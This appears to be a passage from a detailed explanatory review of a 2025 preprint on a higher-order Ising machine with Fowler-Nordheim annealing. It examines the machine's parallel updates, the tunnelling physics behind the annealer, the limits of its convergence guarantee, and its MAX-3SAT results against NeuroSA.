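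Machines can break the colouring rule to some extent and still find good solutions. Aadit and colleagues ran their clocks so fast that some spins updated before their sums were ready, and the machine still often found the ground state. Wu and colleagues updated spins using slightly outdated values of their neighbours, which cut the time to a solution by a factor of 1.75 to 3.16 on three types of problem. However, such machines no longer exactly follow the probabilities that the sampling method prescribes.

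### Why dense problems lose the gain

If every spin shares a term with every other spin, each needs its own colour, and the machine can update only one spin at a time. This happens in the worked example. The term s₁s₂s₃ links the first three spins, s₂s₃s₄ links the last three, and s₁s₄ links the remaining pair, so the four spins need four colours. Wu and colleagues point out that better hardware cannot remove this limit, because it follows from the sampling method.

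Higher-order terms make the problem worse. A term with k spins links every pair of them, so it needs at least k colours, and hard problems with long clauses also have very many clauses. The preprint gives the sizes of its test problems, which are enough to calculate their density, though the figures for the SAT problems are estimates that assume random clauses.

| Problem | Spins | Share of spin pairs with a term in common |
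|---|---|---|
| MAX-CUT, network G15 | 800 | 1.5% |
| MAX-3SAT | 250 | about 10% |
| MAX-5SAT | 250 | about 82% |
| MAX-7SAT | 120 | practically 100% |

Aadit and colleagues found that a few colours were enough when this share was below about 1%. G15 is close to that range. The MAX-7SAT problem, however, would need 120 colours for its 120 spins, so colouring would not allow any parallel updates. The machine avoids the most auxiliary spins on problems with long clauses, but colouring helps it least on hard random problems of this kind.

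How much this matters in practice depends on how densely connected real problems are, and the sources disagree about that. Ahsan and colleagues write that most practical problems are sparse, while Wu and colleagues write that real-world problems frequently map to dense networks. The travelling salesman problem is in between. Each of the 2,500 spins in the 50-city version stands for one city in one place in the tour. The rule that a city has exactly one place links all 50 of that city's spins to each other. The problem therefore needs at least 50 colours, so at most 50 spins can update together on average.

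Ahsan and colleagues suggest two ways to handle dense problems. One is to go back to updating one spin at a time. The other is to make the network sparser before the search starts, using a method from Aadit and colleagues that splits a heavily connected spin into several copies and adds terms that favour settings where the copies agree. In one satisfiability problem with 100 variables, a single spin had 498 neighbours. Splitting reduced the maximum to four neighbours and the number of colours from seven to four, but it increased the number of spins from 531 to 1,935. The higher-order design is meant to avoid extra spins, and Ahsan and colleagues leave open whether faster parallel updates would make up for them.

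### A proposed mapping to dendrites

Ahsan and colleagues also propose that future hardware could copy the structure of dendrites, the branching fibres through which a nerve cell receives its inputs. Each branch would act as one latent neuron, adding up the weighted term outputs that arrive along it and producing a strong signal only if the total crossed a noisy threshold. The cell body would act as a decoder neuron, collecting signals from its branches and reversing the output of one interaction term. A cell with three branches would then represent a third-order term.

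In real dendrites, where and in what order signals arrive can affect whether a branch responds. The proposed mapping simplifies this by counting only the total input within a fixed time window, so the hardware would have to keep those windows roughly synchronised.

The preprint does not discuss a further difficulty, which is that a biological branch belongs to one cell while a spin usually belongs to several terms. In the worked example, the branch for the first spin would have to serve two cells, one for s₁s₂s₃ and one for s₁s₄. If each cell had its own copy of the branch, the copies would need identical noise. Otherwise, one could fire without the other and make the term outputs inconsistent.

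The group points to dendrite-like devices made from ferroelectric transistors as possible hardware. Other researchers have demonstrated these devices, which could allow circuits to be stacked in three dimensions. Neither the group's processor program nor its FPGA circuit uses them, and the preprint reports no experiment with a dendritic Ising machine.

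## Where does the randomness come from, and is it quantum?

The randomness in the reported experiments came from ordinary digital random numbers. The machine is not a quantum computer. The Fowler-Nordheim annealer takes its name from a quantum effect in a real electronic device. Ahsan and colleagues emulated the device's equation digitally and used it to control how quickly the noise shrinks. Their figures below come from the June 2025 preprint.

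### A voltage that falls ever more slowly

The device stores electric charge on a floating gate, a small piece of conductor surrounded by insulating oxide. Electrons lack the energy to get over the oxide barrier, so in classical physics they could not reach the gate. In quantum mechanics, each electron has a small chance of passing through the barrier, an effect called tunnelling. In Fowler-Nordheim tunnelling, a strong electric field tilts the barrier into a triangle, so the electrons have less of it to cross.

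Zhou, Kondapalli and Chakrabartty (2017), in *A Fowler-Nordheim Integrator Can Track the Density of Prime Numbers*, give the current per unit area as

J = αE² exp(−β/E),

where E is the electric field and α and β depend on the material and the temperature. The field is the voltage divided by the oxide's thickness, so the current falls steeply as the voltage drops. With the usual textbook value of β for silicon dioxide, going from 8 volts to 7 across 13 nanometres of oxide cuts the current roughly 400-fold.

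Each electron that reaches the gate lowers its voltage and so makes it harder for the next one to cross. Let V be the voltage and k be β times the oxide's thickness. The voltage then falls at a rate proportional to V² exp(−k/V). Under this law, the quantity exp(k/V) rises at a constant rate, because V² and exp(−k/V) cancel in its derivative. It therefore equals p₀ + p₁t after a time t, and

V = k / ln(p₀ + p₁t).

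*SPoTKD* (2021), a paper on distributing encryption keys with such devices, gives the same formula. The starting voltage determines p₀, and the device's materials and dimensions determine p₁. The voltage falls very slowly because a logarithm grows slowly. Halving the voltage requires squaring the number inside the logarithm.

Zhou and colleagues made eight variants of the device with 13-nanometre oxide. The variants leaked at different rates at first, but all settled into the same 1/log(time) decay. The group thinks this happens because the thinnest spot in the oxide eventually carries almost all the current, so unevenness elsewhere stops mattering. Currents fell to about 10⁻¹⁸ amperes, or a few electrons per second. In another test, the group measured a device from three different starting voltages for up to two weeks each. A single curve covering the equivalent of 1.5 years of operation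 fitted all three sets of measurements. The proportion of prime numbers among the whole numbers up to a given size falls in a similar way, which explains the paper's title.

### From a clock to a memory

A voltage that falls predictably can serve as a clock that needs no power while it runs. *A CMOS Timer-Injector Integrated Circuit for Self-Powered Sensing of Time-of-Occurrence*, a 2017 paper by Zhou and Chakrabartty, describes a four-by-four array of these timers that stayed within 1% of a software clock for 100 hours.

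In *A self-powered analog sensor-data-logging device based on Fowler-Nordheim dynamical systems*, Mehta, Aono and Chakrabartty (2020) used two matched devices to record a signal. Both start at the same leakage rate, and the signal speeds up or slows down the leak in only one of them. The resulting voltage difference records the signal, while temperature changes affect both devices and largely cancel. A 100-millivolt pulse lasting two minutes left a difference of 0.8 to 1.5 millivolts, which had shrunk to 0.5 to 0.6 millivolts by the end of the three-hour test. The logger also recorded pulses with its power supply disconnected. *Quantum tunneling pushes the limits of self-powered sensors*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that such sensors can run for more than a year.

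Mehta, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *An adaptive synaptic array using Fowler–Nordheim dynamic analog memory*, used the same arrangement to store the adjustable weights in machine learning, with each weight held as the voltage difference between two devices. Early on, a 5-femtojoule pulse changed a weight by 1 millivolt, but only 30% of the change remained after 40 seconds. Nine minutes into the run, the same change took a pulse of ten times the voltage, and 95% of it remained after 40 seconds. The weights are easy to change at first and gradually become fixed, much as spins do in simulated annealing.

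The group built and measured real tunnelling devices for all of this work. Patents on the underlying systems name Chakrabartty as an inventor.

### NeuroSA

Theorists showed in the 1980s that simulated annealing eventually reaches a ground state if the temperature falls slowly enough, in proportion to 1/log(time). Chen, Xiao and colleagues, who published NeuroSA in 2025, pointed out that this cooling curve follows the same kind of equation as the voltage in a Fowler-Nordheim device. They used the equation to set the temperature in a network of spiking neurons.

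NeuroSA has an ON neuron and an OFF neuron for each spin. They switch the spin in the same way that neuron pairs in the new machine switch the term outputs they hold. Each neuron adds up the weighted spikes from linked spins and fires when its total exceeds a noisy threshold shared by the pair. Firing subtracts a large constant from the neuron's own total and adds the same constant to its partner's, so the two must fire alternately.

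The main tests were MAX-CUT problems on networks of 800 to 10,000 nodes from the Gset, a public collection. Chen and colleagues ran each network five times for 10⁸ steps, with the same settings throughout. Every run found a cut at least 98.9% as large as the largest known. They extended some runs to 10¹¹ steps, but none beat the record.

NeuroSA beat some earlier results on the maximum independent set problem, which asks for the largest group of nodes with no links between them. On networks of 10 to 5,000 nodes from a suite called NeuroBench, it found sets 94% to 111% as large as the previous best. These percentages can exaggerate small differences, since finding 17 nodes instead of 18 gives 94%.

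On G15, the 800-node network that the new machine also had to solve, Chen and colleagues compared exponential, Gaussian and uniform noise, and also tried several cooling schedules. Exponential noise with logarithmic cooling came closest to the record, while Gaussian noise, a common choice in earlier machines, sometimes gave much worse cuts. Five parallel runs of 10⁸ steps gave more consistent results than a single run of 5 × 10⁸.

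The group also ran NeuroSA on SpiNNaker2, a chip with many small processors that can simulate more than 152,000 neurons. The solutions were at least as good as those from a conventional processor, and on three 800-node problems the chip used less energy to reach them. This work already used a digital emulation of the tunnelling device.

### Turning the acceptance rule into a noisy threshold

Both machines use a threshold that follows directly from the acceptance rule of simulated annealing. With τ for the temperature and u for the random number between 0 and 1, a flip goes ahead if

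exp(−ΔE/τ) > u.

Taking logarithms gives −ΔE/τ > ln u. Multiplying by −τ reverses the inequality, so the rule becomes

ΔE < −τ ln u.

The logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is negative, so the right-hand side is positive. If u is 0.5, the flip goes ahead as long as it raises the energy by less than 0.69τ. If u is 0.01, the threshold is 4.6τ. Because −ln u follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, its chance of exceeding any positive number x is exp(−x). The chance that the threshold exceeds a given ΔE is therefore exp(−ΔE/τ), as in the original rule.

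A latent neuron's sum is half of ΔE. Ahsan and colleagues compare this sum with the threshold without multiplying it by 2, which has the same effect as doubling the temperature.

They also include a constant B, which multiplies the exponential in the acceptance rule, and a tiny constant ε, which prevents the computer from taking the logarithm of zero. The random factor is ln(u/B + ε). Its mean would be about −1 if B were 1, but the preprint gives −0.083703 for the main MAX-3SAT tests. Setting B to 0.4 and ε to one millionth reproduces this figure to all six decimal places, so these were probably the values used.

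With B = 0.4, the threshold is below zero in 60% of draws, so a flip that leaves the energy unchanged goes ahead only 40% of the time. The textbook rule always accepts such a flip. Some small improvements also fail, but any flip with a sum below about −0.92τ always goes ahead.

This matters because simulated annealing normally relies on detailed balance, a condition on the chances of moving in each direction between two settings. It ensures that, at a fixed temperature, the search visits each setting with the frequency set by its energy. Chen and colleagues write that any noise other than exponential would violate this condition. That claim is too strong, because logistic noise also satisfies the condition and gives the heat-bath rule, another standard form of simulated annealing. But exponential noise shifted by B = 0.4 does not satisfy it exactly, and favours low energies somewhat more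 than the textbook rule does.

The second source of noise is a Bernoulli variable, which works like a weighted coin toss and randomly gates each latent neuron. Most of the time, it moves the neuron's threshold so far that the neuron cannot fire. The versions for ordinary processors and the FPGA use an arbiter or graph colouring instead of this gate, and their only noise is the exponential noise.

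On the FPGA board, software on a built-in processor generates this noise as 16-bit numbers and streams them to the solver circuit, which uses one per clock tick. On G15, about 114 spins update in each tick, and all of them would share the same random number. NeuroSA is designed to have separate noise in each neuron. Sharing makes spins of the same colour more likely to flip together, but it does not change how often any one spin flips.

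### The cooling schedule

The temperature in the new machine follows

τ(t) = τ₀ / ln(1 + t/C),

with C = 80,000 in all the experiments. The time t starts at 1 and increases by a fixed amount, Δ, at each step of the search, so a larger Δ means faster cooling. For the main MAX-3SAT tests on a conventional processor, τ₀ was 0.15625 and Δ was 0.002. The last column of the table shows what the temperature would be if it fell exactly in proportion to 1/t.

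| Steps | Time, t | Temperature, τ | Exact 1/t decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| 10⁴ | 21 | 595 | 595 |
| 10⁶ | 2,001 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| 10⁷ | 20,001 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 4 × 10⁷ | 80,001 | 0.225 | 0.156 |
| 10⁸ | 200,001 | 0.125 | 0.062 |

For most of the fall in temperature, the two columns are almost the same. When t is much smaller than C, ln(1 + t/C) is close to t/C, so the temperature is close to τ₀C/t. The logarithm makes a large difference only once t approaches C, about 40 million steps here, and by then the temperature has fallen from 12,500 to 0.225. After that it falls much more slowly. Extending the run tenfold, from 10⁸ to 10⁹ steps, would lower it only from 0.125 to 0.048.

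The search starts far hotter than it needs to. At a temperature of 12,500, a flip with a sum of +12 is only 0.1% less likely to succeed than one that leaves the energy unchanged, so the spins change almost at random. The temperature stays above 10 for about the first 600,000 steps. The preprint's description of this hot phase as mainly following the energy downhill does not fit its own acceptance rule. Chen and colleagues found that NeuroSA reached 95% of the best known cut 10,000 times faster when it started cold. The cold start did not improve the final result, and they suggest reheating the machine afterwards to help it escape local minima.

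The FPGA runs that test different cooling speeds never reach the logarithmic part. Each lasts 320 microseconds, or 32,000 noise samples at the chip's 100 MHz clock rate. τ₀ is 0.0005, so the temperature starts at 40. Ahsan and colleagues tried eight values of Δ, from 0.004 to 0.512. With the slowest cooling, t ends at 129 and the temperature at 0.31. With the fastest, t ends at 16,385, about a fifth of C, and the temperature is still within about 10% of an exact 1/t decay.

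A program that divided 40 by t would have produced almost the same temperatures. These runs therefore show how well the machine works with rapid cooling, but they provide little evidence about logarithmic cooling, which the guarantee of reaching a ground state depends on. Logarithmic cooling did better than 1/t cooling in the comparison of schedules on G15, but that comparison tested NeuroSA, not the new machine's mixture of the two.

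### Why the group emulated the device

Ahsan and colleagues explain that a physical device would have needed an analogue-to-digital converter with more than 16 bits of precision. A 16-bit converter distinguishes 65,536 levels. If these were evenly spaced between 0 and 12,500, each step would be about 0.19, which is larger than the final temperature of 0.125 in the table. The converter could not distinguish the temperatures in the last part of the run from zero.

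The emulation uses 64-bit thresholds in most experiments on conventional processors and 16-bit thresholds on the FPGA. The group notes that lower precision increases the time needed to reach a given quality of solution.

A physical device would also have trouble reproducing the hot phase. The emulated schedule has a 1 inside the logarithm where the device's formula has p₀, and p₀ equals 1 only if the starting voltage is infinite. For 13 nanometres of silicon dioxide, k is around 300 volts, so starting at 8 volts gives a p₀ of about e⁴⁰. The device's voltage would therefore decline gradually from the start rather than fall 100,000-fold in one run. The group expects to adjust the scale and timing of the decay to fit the algorithm, but changing the scale alone would not produce the steep early drop.

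Real devices might be more useful as a source of noise. Generating good random numbers takes a lot of energy, and electrons tunnel at unpredictable moments. If they tunnel independently at a steady rate, the waiting times between them follow an exponential distribution, the kind of noise the threshold needs. The group plans to investigate this. However, the currents would have to be much larger than in the 2017 devices. Even one electron per clock tick at 100 MHz is a current of 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ amperes, about 16 million times the 10⁻¹⁸ amperes Zhou and colleagues measured.

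### Is the machine quantum?

Adding a real tunnelling device would not make the search itself quantum. Electrons would tunnel inside the device, but the rest of the machine would only receive a temperature or a random number from it. Each spin would still be an ordinary bit with a definite value at every step.

In the earlier two-spin example, the machine would still have to accept a worse setting before reaching the ground state. It uses noise to get over this barrier, as any simulated annealing program does. Quantum annealers can tunnel between settings because their spins are quantum bits.

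WashU's announcement blurs this distinction. It describes Fowler-Nordheim annealing as a source of randomness that lets the machine "tunnel" directly to the best solution. This is wrong as a description of how the spins move. The route isn't direct either, since the main MAX-3SAT tests allow up to 100 million steps. Its description of simulated annealing as a form of quantum computing has the same problem.

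IISc's term, "quantum-inspired", is more accurate, and IISc adds that the approach builds on CMOS, the standard technology for making computer chips. But only the temperature equation is quantum-inspired. The logarithmic schedule came from the mathematics of classical simulated annealing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that mechanisms other than Fowler-Nordheim tunnelling could provide the annealing, and in the reported experiments a few lines of ordinary code provided it.

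## What does the guarantee of an answer amount to?

Under the guarantee, a machine that cools slowly enough and never stops becomes ever more certain to be in a ground state. The guarantee has no deadline, so it does not cover a run of six months or any other fixed length. In the experiments, the group also cooled its machine too fast for the guarantee to apply. The group's figures below come from the June 2025 preprint.

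### From a theorem to a promise

According to WashU's announcement, the machines are guaranteed to find a needle in a haystack, and there will be an answer at the end whether the search takes six months or a year. Chakrabartty contrasts this with Deep Thought, the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that takes millions of years to produce the answer "42". He says of the new machines, "After six months, something useful will show up."

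Ahsan and colleagues make a narrower claim in the preprint: that the machine converges "asymptotically" to the ground state, meaning as the number of steps grows without limit. This would still be true even if reaching the answer took millions of years.

The mathematics dates from the 1980s. In 1984 Stuart and Donald Geman proved that a form of simulated annealing converges if the temperature after t steps is c/ln(1 + t) and the constant c is large enough. Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, showed that the probability of being in a ground state tends to one if and only if c is at least the depth of the deepest local minimum that is not a ground state.

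The depth of a local minimum is the smallest climb in energy that lets the search reach a better setting. In the earlier two-spin example, the setting with both spins at −1 has an energy of 0, and every route to the ground state passes through an energy of 2. Its depth is therefore 2, and c must be at least 2.

### Why slow cooling works

At temperature T, an attempt to climb out of a local minimum of depth d succeeds with probability of about exp(−d/T). If T is c/ln(1 + t), this probability equals 1/(1 + t)^(d/c), so it shrinks as the run goes on. The guarantee depends on whether it shrinks slowly enough.

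The expected number of escapes is the sum of the probabilities for all the steps. If c equals d, the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows without limit. If c is half of d, the sum is 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, which never exceeds 0.65. The National Academies' *Probability and Algorithms* (1992) explains the theorem this way. When the sum is infinite, the Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that infinitely many escape attempts succeed.

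The two-spin example shows how sharp the condition is. Suppose the search starts with both spins at −1. If c is 2, it leaves this setting at step t with probability 1/(1 + t). The chance that it has not moved after n steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1), which equals 1/(n + 1) and shrinks to zero. If c is 1, the chance that it never leaves this wrong setting is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 and so on, which equals exactly one half.

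The search also has to stay in the ground state once it gets there. Leaving requires a climb of 6, so when c is 2 the probability of leaving is 1/(1 + t)³ at each step, and the expected number of departures is about 0.2 even over an infinite run. The search eventually reaches the ground state and stays there. With a larger c it may keep leaving, but it spends a shrinking share of its time elsewhere.

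### What the guarantee costs

Reaching a temperature T takes about e^(c/T) steps, so halving the temperature squares the number of steps. The table shows this effect for c = 10, along with the time needed at 100 million steps per second, the clock rate of the group's FPGA.

| Temperature | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000 | 0.2 milliseconds |
| 0.5 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 5 seconds |
| 0.25 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 75 years |
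| 0.125 | 5.5 × 10³⁴ | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ years |

After six months, this machine would have cooled to 0.286. Another six months would bring it down to 0.280.

How cold it has to get depends on how many settings are nearly as good as the best. Suppose that for every ground state there are a million settings with an energy one unit higher. At equilibrium, the ground states would be as likely in total as those higher-energy settings only when the temperature had fallen to about 0.072. With c = 10, cooling that far takes 10⁶⁰ steps, roughly the number needed to check every combination of 200 yes/no choices.

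### Other methods with the same guarantee

Exhaustive search has a stronger guarantee. It finds the optimum after at most 2ᴺ steps for N spins and proves that nothing better exists. Searching 250 variables this way is infeasible, but the smallest MAX-3SAT problems in the preprint have only 20. Each has 1,048,576 possible settings, about 1% of the 100 million steps the group allowed for a run.

Random guessing also finds the optimum eventually. If only one setting is best, 2ᴺ guesses have a 63% chance of finding it, and 4.6 times as many have a 99% chance. As in the theorem, the probability tends to one as the guesses continue, provided that the computer records its best guess so far.

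Simulated annealing at a fixed temperature would do the same, because it can reach any setting from any other. Logarithmic cooling is necessary only for the stronger result that the machine's current setting is almost certainly a ground state. A user who records the best setting found so far does not need that result.

Any search that records the best setting it has found can return an answer after six months. For a MAX-3SAT problem with 250 variables and 1,065 clauses, a machine that made 100 million random guesses per second for six months would typically find a setting that satisfies about 95% of the clauses. The preprint's pseudocode returns the last setting of the run instead of the best one. The FPGA version sends back the number of satisfied clauses at every clock tick and can stop when that number reaches a target.

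The theorem also gives the user no way to tell when the search has succeeded. A setting that satisfies every clause is obviously optimal, but a user who finds a large cut can't tell from its size whether a larger one exists. The best known cut of the network G15 has 3,050 links, and Ahsan and colleagues describe its ground state as unknown.

Some algorithms do guarantee a certain quality within a reasonable time. For MAX-CUT, the Goemans–Williamson algorithm produces cuts that average at least 87.8% of the maximum, and its running time grows only moderately with the size of the network. Chen and colleagues, who built NeuroSA, object that such a bound does not show how much the results vary between runs.

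For MAX-3SAT, Johan Håstad proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee satisfying more than seven-eighths of the achievable clauses on every problem, unless all problems in NP have fast solutions. Setting the variables by coin toss already achieves that fraction on average. No machine should therefore be expected to guarantee much better answers on every problem by a fixed date.

A guarantee also doesn't help a user who has set up the wrong problem. WashU warns that researchers using some supercomputers could wait a year for nothing if they got the prompt wrong. The same could happen with a discovery machine, because a ground state is the best answer only to the problem that the weights describe.

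### Did the experiments meet the condition?

Ahsan and colleagues do not compare their cooling schedules with Hajek's condition, but their supplement gives enough information to do so. In its formula for MAX-3SAT, a satisfied clause contributes −1 to the energy and a failed clause contributes +7, so each additional failed clause raises the energy by 8. Every climb is therefore a multiple of 8, which means that a local minimum that traps the search is at least 8 deep and c must be at least 8.

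The latent neurons work with half the energy change, so late in a long run the group's schedule, τ₀/ln(1 + t/C), behaves like Hajek's with c equal to 2τ₀. The constant C and the time step Δ affect when the machine reaches a given temperature, but not whether the sum of escape probabilities is finite. For MAX-3SAT, τ₀ would have to be at least 4.

| Experiment | τ₀ used | Smallest τ₀ that could meet the condition | Shortfall |
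|---|---|---|---|
| Main MAX-3SAT tests | 0.15625 | 4 | 26-fold |
| MAX-3SAT cooling tests on the FPGA | 0.0005 | 4 | 8,000-fold |
| MAX-CUT on G15 | 0.000375 | 0.5 | 1,300-fold |

For MAX-CUT, the calculation uses the supplement's weights, with which losing one cut link raises the energy by 1.

These minimum values are conservative because deeper minima would require a larger τ₀, and nobody has reported the actual depths for the test problems. The condition would be easier to meet only if a problem had no traps, which is very unlikely for problems this hard.

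The energy scale is less certain because the group could have rescaled the weights in its program. If each failed MAX-3SAT clause counted as 1 instead of 8, the required τ₀ would be 0.5, and the values used would still be too small, by factors of 3 and 1,000. The group's noise and how it chooses which spins to update also differ slightly from the textbook algorithm, but constant factors in the escape probabilities would not turn a finite sum into an infinite one.

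The values are small because of how the group set the schedule. For MAX-CUT, it chose a starting temperature slightly above the largest energy change in a few trial iterations, which gave 20 or 30 depending on the network. It then divided this temperature by C (80,000) to get τ₀. It used the same procedure for the FPGA's cooling tests. The calculation doesn't use the depth of the local minima, even though Chen and colleagues had correctly identified that depth as the constant the theorem requires.

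A schedule that fails the condition can still find ground states, and the group's often did, but the theorem does not explain those successes. It also does not support the preprint's statement that NeuroSA, with the same schedule, is guaranteed to solve the problems it missed if it runs long enough.

### What finite precision does

The theorem assumes that the noisy threshold can occasionally be large enough to allow any climb in energy. This holds in theory because −ln u grows without limit as the random number u approaches zero. But a computer has only finitely many values for u, so the noise has a maximum. The threshold is the noise multiplied by the temperature, so its maximum falls as the temperature falls. Once that maximum is below the smallest possible rise in energy, the machine can never again accept a worse setting.

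The small constant ε in the preprint's formula imposes such a ceiling. In the main MAX-3SAT tests, the inferred ε of one millionth limits the threshold to 13.8τ. A flip that adds one failed clause has a sum of 4, so it becomes impossible once τ is below 0.29. With the group's settings, this happens after about 29 million of the 100 million steps. From then on, the search can only improve or move between equally good assignments, so it cannot climb out of a local minimum.

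That figure depends on the inferred value of ε and on the supplement's energy scale. If a failed clause counted as 1, the cut-off would come after about 3 billion steps, long after the end of the run. In addition, the FPGA stores thresholds as 16-bit whole numbers, so a small enough threshold rounds to zero.

Ahsan and colleagues write that the annealer maintains a finite probability of escape even at low temperatures. This is true of ideal exponential noise, but not of noise with an upper limit.

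The ceiling would hardly matter in practice for a schedule that did meet Hajek's condition. With c = 10 and a smallest rise of one unit, a limit of 13.8 times the temperature would stop uphill moves only after 10⁶⁰ steps. Finite precision rules out the strict guarantee on any digital machine that cools towards zero in this way, but it would affect an actual run only if the machine cooled much faster.

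### The case for the guarantee

Chen and colleagues argue that the theorem gives designers a principled way to choose a cooling schedule. In machines that rely on the physical noise of their components, engineers have to adjust that noise by experiment, with no proof that the result will converge. The researchers expect a machine that reproduces simulated annealing with the right schedule to give good solutions consistently across runs.

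The researchers also think the guarantee is useful when the best known solution may not be optimal, because a long enough run could find a better one if it exists. In MAX-CUT, even one more cut link can matter, because it may require an arrangement that nobody has found before. They acknowledge that simulated annealing can be very slow, and give this as a reason to build specialised hardware.

The theorem makes logarithmic cooling a reasonable starting point, but it concerns the limit of an infinite run. Only experiments can show how consistent the results are after 100 million steps. The preprint's main comparison cannot show what the schedule contributes, because both machines use the same one. Other schedules also have theoretical support. Olivier Catoni showed in 1992 that, for runs of a fixed length, schedules with exponentially falling temperatures can come close to the best possible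 performance.

WashU presents the convergence guarantee as distinguishing this architecture from earlier higher-order machines. But the guarantee depends on the search rule and the cooling schedule, and it applies to interactions of any order. Geman and Geman's proof covers the heat-bath rule, which machines built from probabilistic bits use. The higher-order machine that Nikhar and colleagues described in 2024 is one of these, so it would have the same guarantee if it cooled slowly enough and its noise were ideal.

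### Longer runs on G15

Ahsan and colleagues tested the effect of longer runs on three MAX-CUT networks with 800 nodes each. They ran the FPGA 1,000 times at each of three cooling speeds and counted how often it reached the best known cut. Slower cooling made the runs proportionally longer.

| Maximum steps per run | G4 | G11 | G15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11.3% | 7.5% | 5.3% |
| 10 million | 25.4% | 49.8% | 6.5% |
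| 100 million | 55.4% | 99.8% | 6.7% |

Longer runs helped a great deal on G4 and G11. On G15, runs a hundred times longer made no clear difference, since chance could explain the change from 5.3% to 6.7% in samples of this size. Ahsan and colleagues connect this with an earlier finding from NeuroSA that small improvements near the best known solution can take exponentially longer.

The result is consistent with the theorem. On G15, all three schedules lower the temperature from 30 to about 0.1 and differ only in how slowly they do so. The time t never exceeds 301, so these runs, like the FPGA's cooling tests, never reach the logarithmic part of the schedule.

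A hundred runs of 1 million steps take as many steps in total as one run of 100 million. At the measured success rates, the hundred short runs on G15 would have a 99.6% chance of reaching the best known cut at least once, compared with 6.7% for the long run. The short runs would also do better on G4, and about equally well on G11. For networks like these, a user with six months of machine time would do better to restart the search many times than to wait for one slow run to converge.

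## Does it find better solutions than the earlier pairwise machine?

On MAX-3SAT problems, the new machine found better solutions than NeuroSA, the earlier pairwise machine. With the same cooling schedule and step limit, it satisfied every clause in nearly all of its runs, while NeuroSA did so reliably only on the smallest problems. NeuroSA still satisfied about 99% or more of the clauses.

The evidence from other problems is weaker. Ahsan and colleagues plotted how both machines searched one small parity problem but gave no success rates for it. They tested only the new machine on problems with clauses of five and seven variables. All these experiments ran on ordinary processors. The group's figures below come from the June 2025 preprint.

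### A parity problem with ten equations

The parity problem has ten variables and ten equations. Each equation contains three variables, and each variable appears in three equations. The group built the equations around a known solution.

Gaussian elimination solves such a problem easily by combining equations. Adding two equations that share a variable cancels that variable, and repeating this eventually leaves equations with a single unknown. The number of operations grows with the cube of the number of variables, so ten variables need at most about a thousand.

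An annealer only measures how many equations a flip would fix or break, and never combines equations. Suppose nine of the ten equations hold. Flipping a variable in the broken equation fixes that equation but breaks the two others that contain the variable, and flipping any other variable breaks three. Every setting with exactly one broken equation is therefore a local minimum, and it may differ from the solution in many variables. If the ten equations are independent, there is one solution and ten such minima. Ahsan and colleagues compare the energy landscape to an egg carton.

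Both machines started from the same spins and followed the same cooling schedule, but NeuroSA worked on the paired version of the problem, which has 20 spins. To plot the search, the group counted how often each neuron fired within a sliding time window, which gave ten firing rates for the new machine and 20 for NeuroSA. The group then used principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising many measurements in a few, to reduce each set to three coordinates, which it smoothed and drew as a path. The new machine's path reached the ground state quickly, while NeuroSA's wandered for a long time first.

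Chen and colleagues had already plotted NeuroSA's search this way for a ten-node MAX-CUT network. The path lingered near one of two mirror-image ground states and sometimes crossed to the other. On the parity problem, neither machine stayed in the ground state for long, so Ahsan and colleagues ended each path at the machine's first brief stay there.

The plot is consistent with auxiliary spins making the search longer, but it shows only one problem and one path per machine, and chance alone can make one run much longer than another. The two path lengths are also not directly comparable, because each path has its own coordinates. If the group's program contained the sign error in the printed formula for rewriting parity equations, NeuroSA was searching for the wrong answer to some of the equations. However, NeuroSA eventually reached the ground state, which suggests that the program was correct.

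The constant-factor speed-up that Nikhar and colleagues found is a better guide to this type of problem, because they studied how running time grew with problem size.

### MAX-3SAT with up to 250 variables

For the main comparison, Ahsan and colleagues took the first four satisfiable problems in the SATLIB library at each of four sizes (20, 100, 175 and 250 variables). They tested three solvers: NeuroSA on the paired version, the new machine flipping one spin at a time, and the new machine with graph colouring. Each solver ran each problem 100 times from random starting spins, for up to 100 million steps, giving 400 runs per solver at each size.

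The group then counted how many runs reached each of five thresholds, from 99.2% of the clauses satisfied to 100%. Setting the variables by coin toss satisfies 87.5% on average, so all five thresholds are demanding. The table shows how many failed clauses each threshold allows.

| Variables | Clauses | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
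| 100 | 430 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 175 | 753 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 250 | 1,065 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

At 20 variables, the five thresholds are equivalent because a single failed clause lowers the score to 98.9%, below all of them. NeuroSA met them in every run. On the larger problems, the share of NeuroSA's runs that met the threshold fell sharply as the threshold approached 100%. The new machine's share stayed almost level up to 100%, apart from a slight dip at 250 variables in the version without colouring.

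The group also measured how many steps each solver needed to satisfy every clause. It counted a failed run as 100 million steps and took the median over all runs. For NeuroSA, this median approached the 100-million limit at every size above 20 variables, so at least about half of its runs failed or finished near the limit. The counting rule favours NeuroSA, since a failed run would have needed more than 100 million steps.

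When NeuroSA did satisfy every clause, it needed roughly ten times as many steps as the new machine. The preprint gives the difference as "more than an order of magnitude" in the text but "almost an order of magnitude" in a figure caption. The comparison leaves out NeuroSA's failed runs, which again favours NeuroSA.

Ahsan and colleagues think that comparing step counts understates their machine's advantage, because it stores only the connections a problem uses and so needs less time per step. This extra advantage is probably small for three-variable clauses. If both programs stored only nonzero entries, the new machine's table for the largest problems would have up to 9,835 entries and NeuroSA's up to 12,780.

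### How much of the difference comes from the pairs?

Both machines use the same annealer, cooling schedule and starting conditions, so most of the difference should come from rewriting the problem in pairs. The structure of the paired problem suggests two ways the rewriting slows NeuroSA down.

First, most of NeuroSA's flips do not change a variable of the original problem. In the largest problems, 1,065 of its 1,315 spins are auxiliary. NeuroSA flips one spin at a time, and early in the run almost any flip can succeed, so about four in five go to auxiliary spins.

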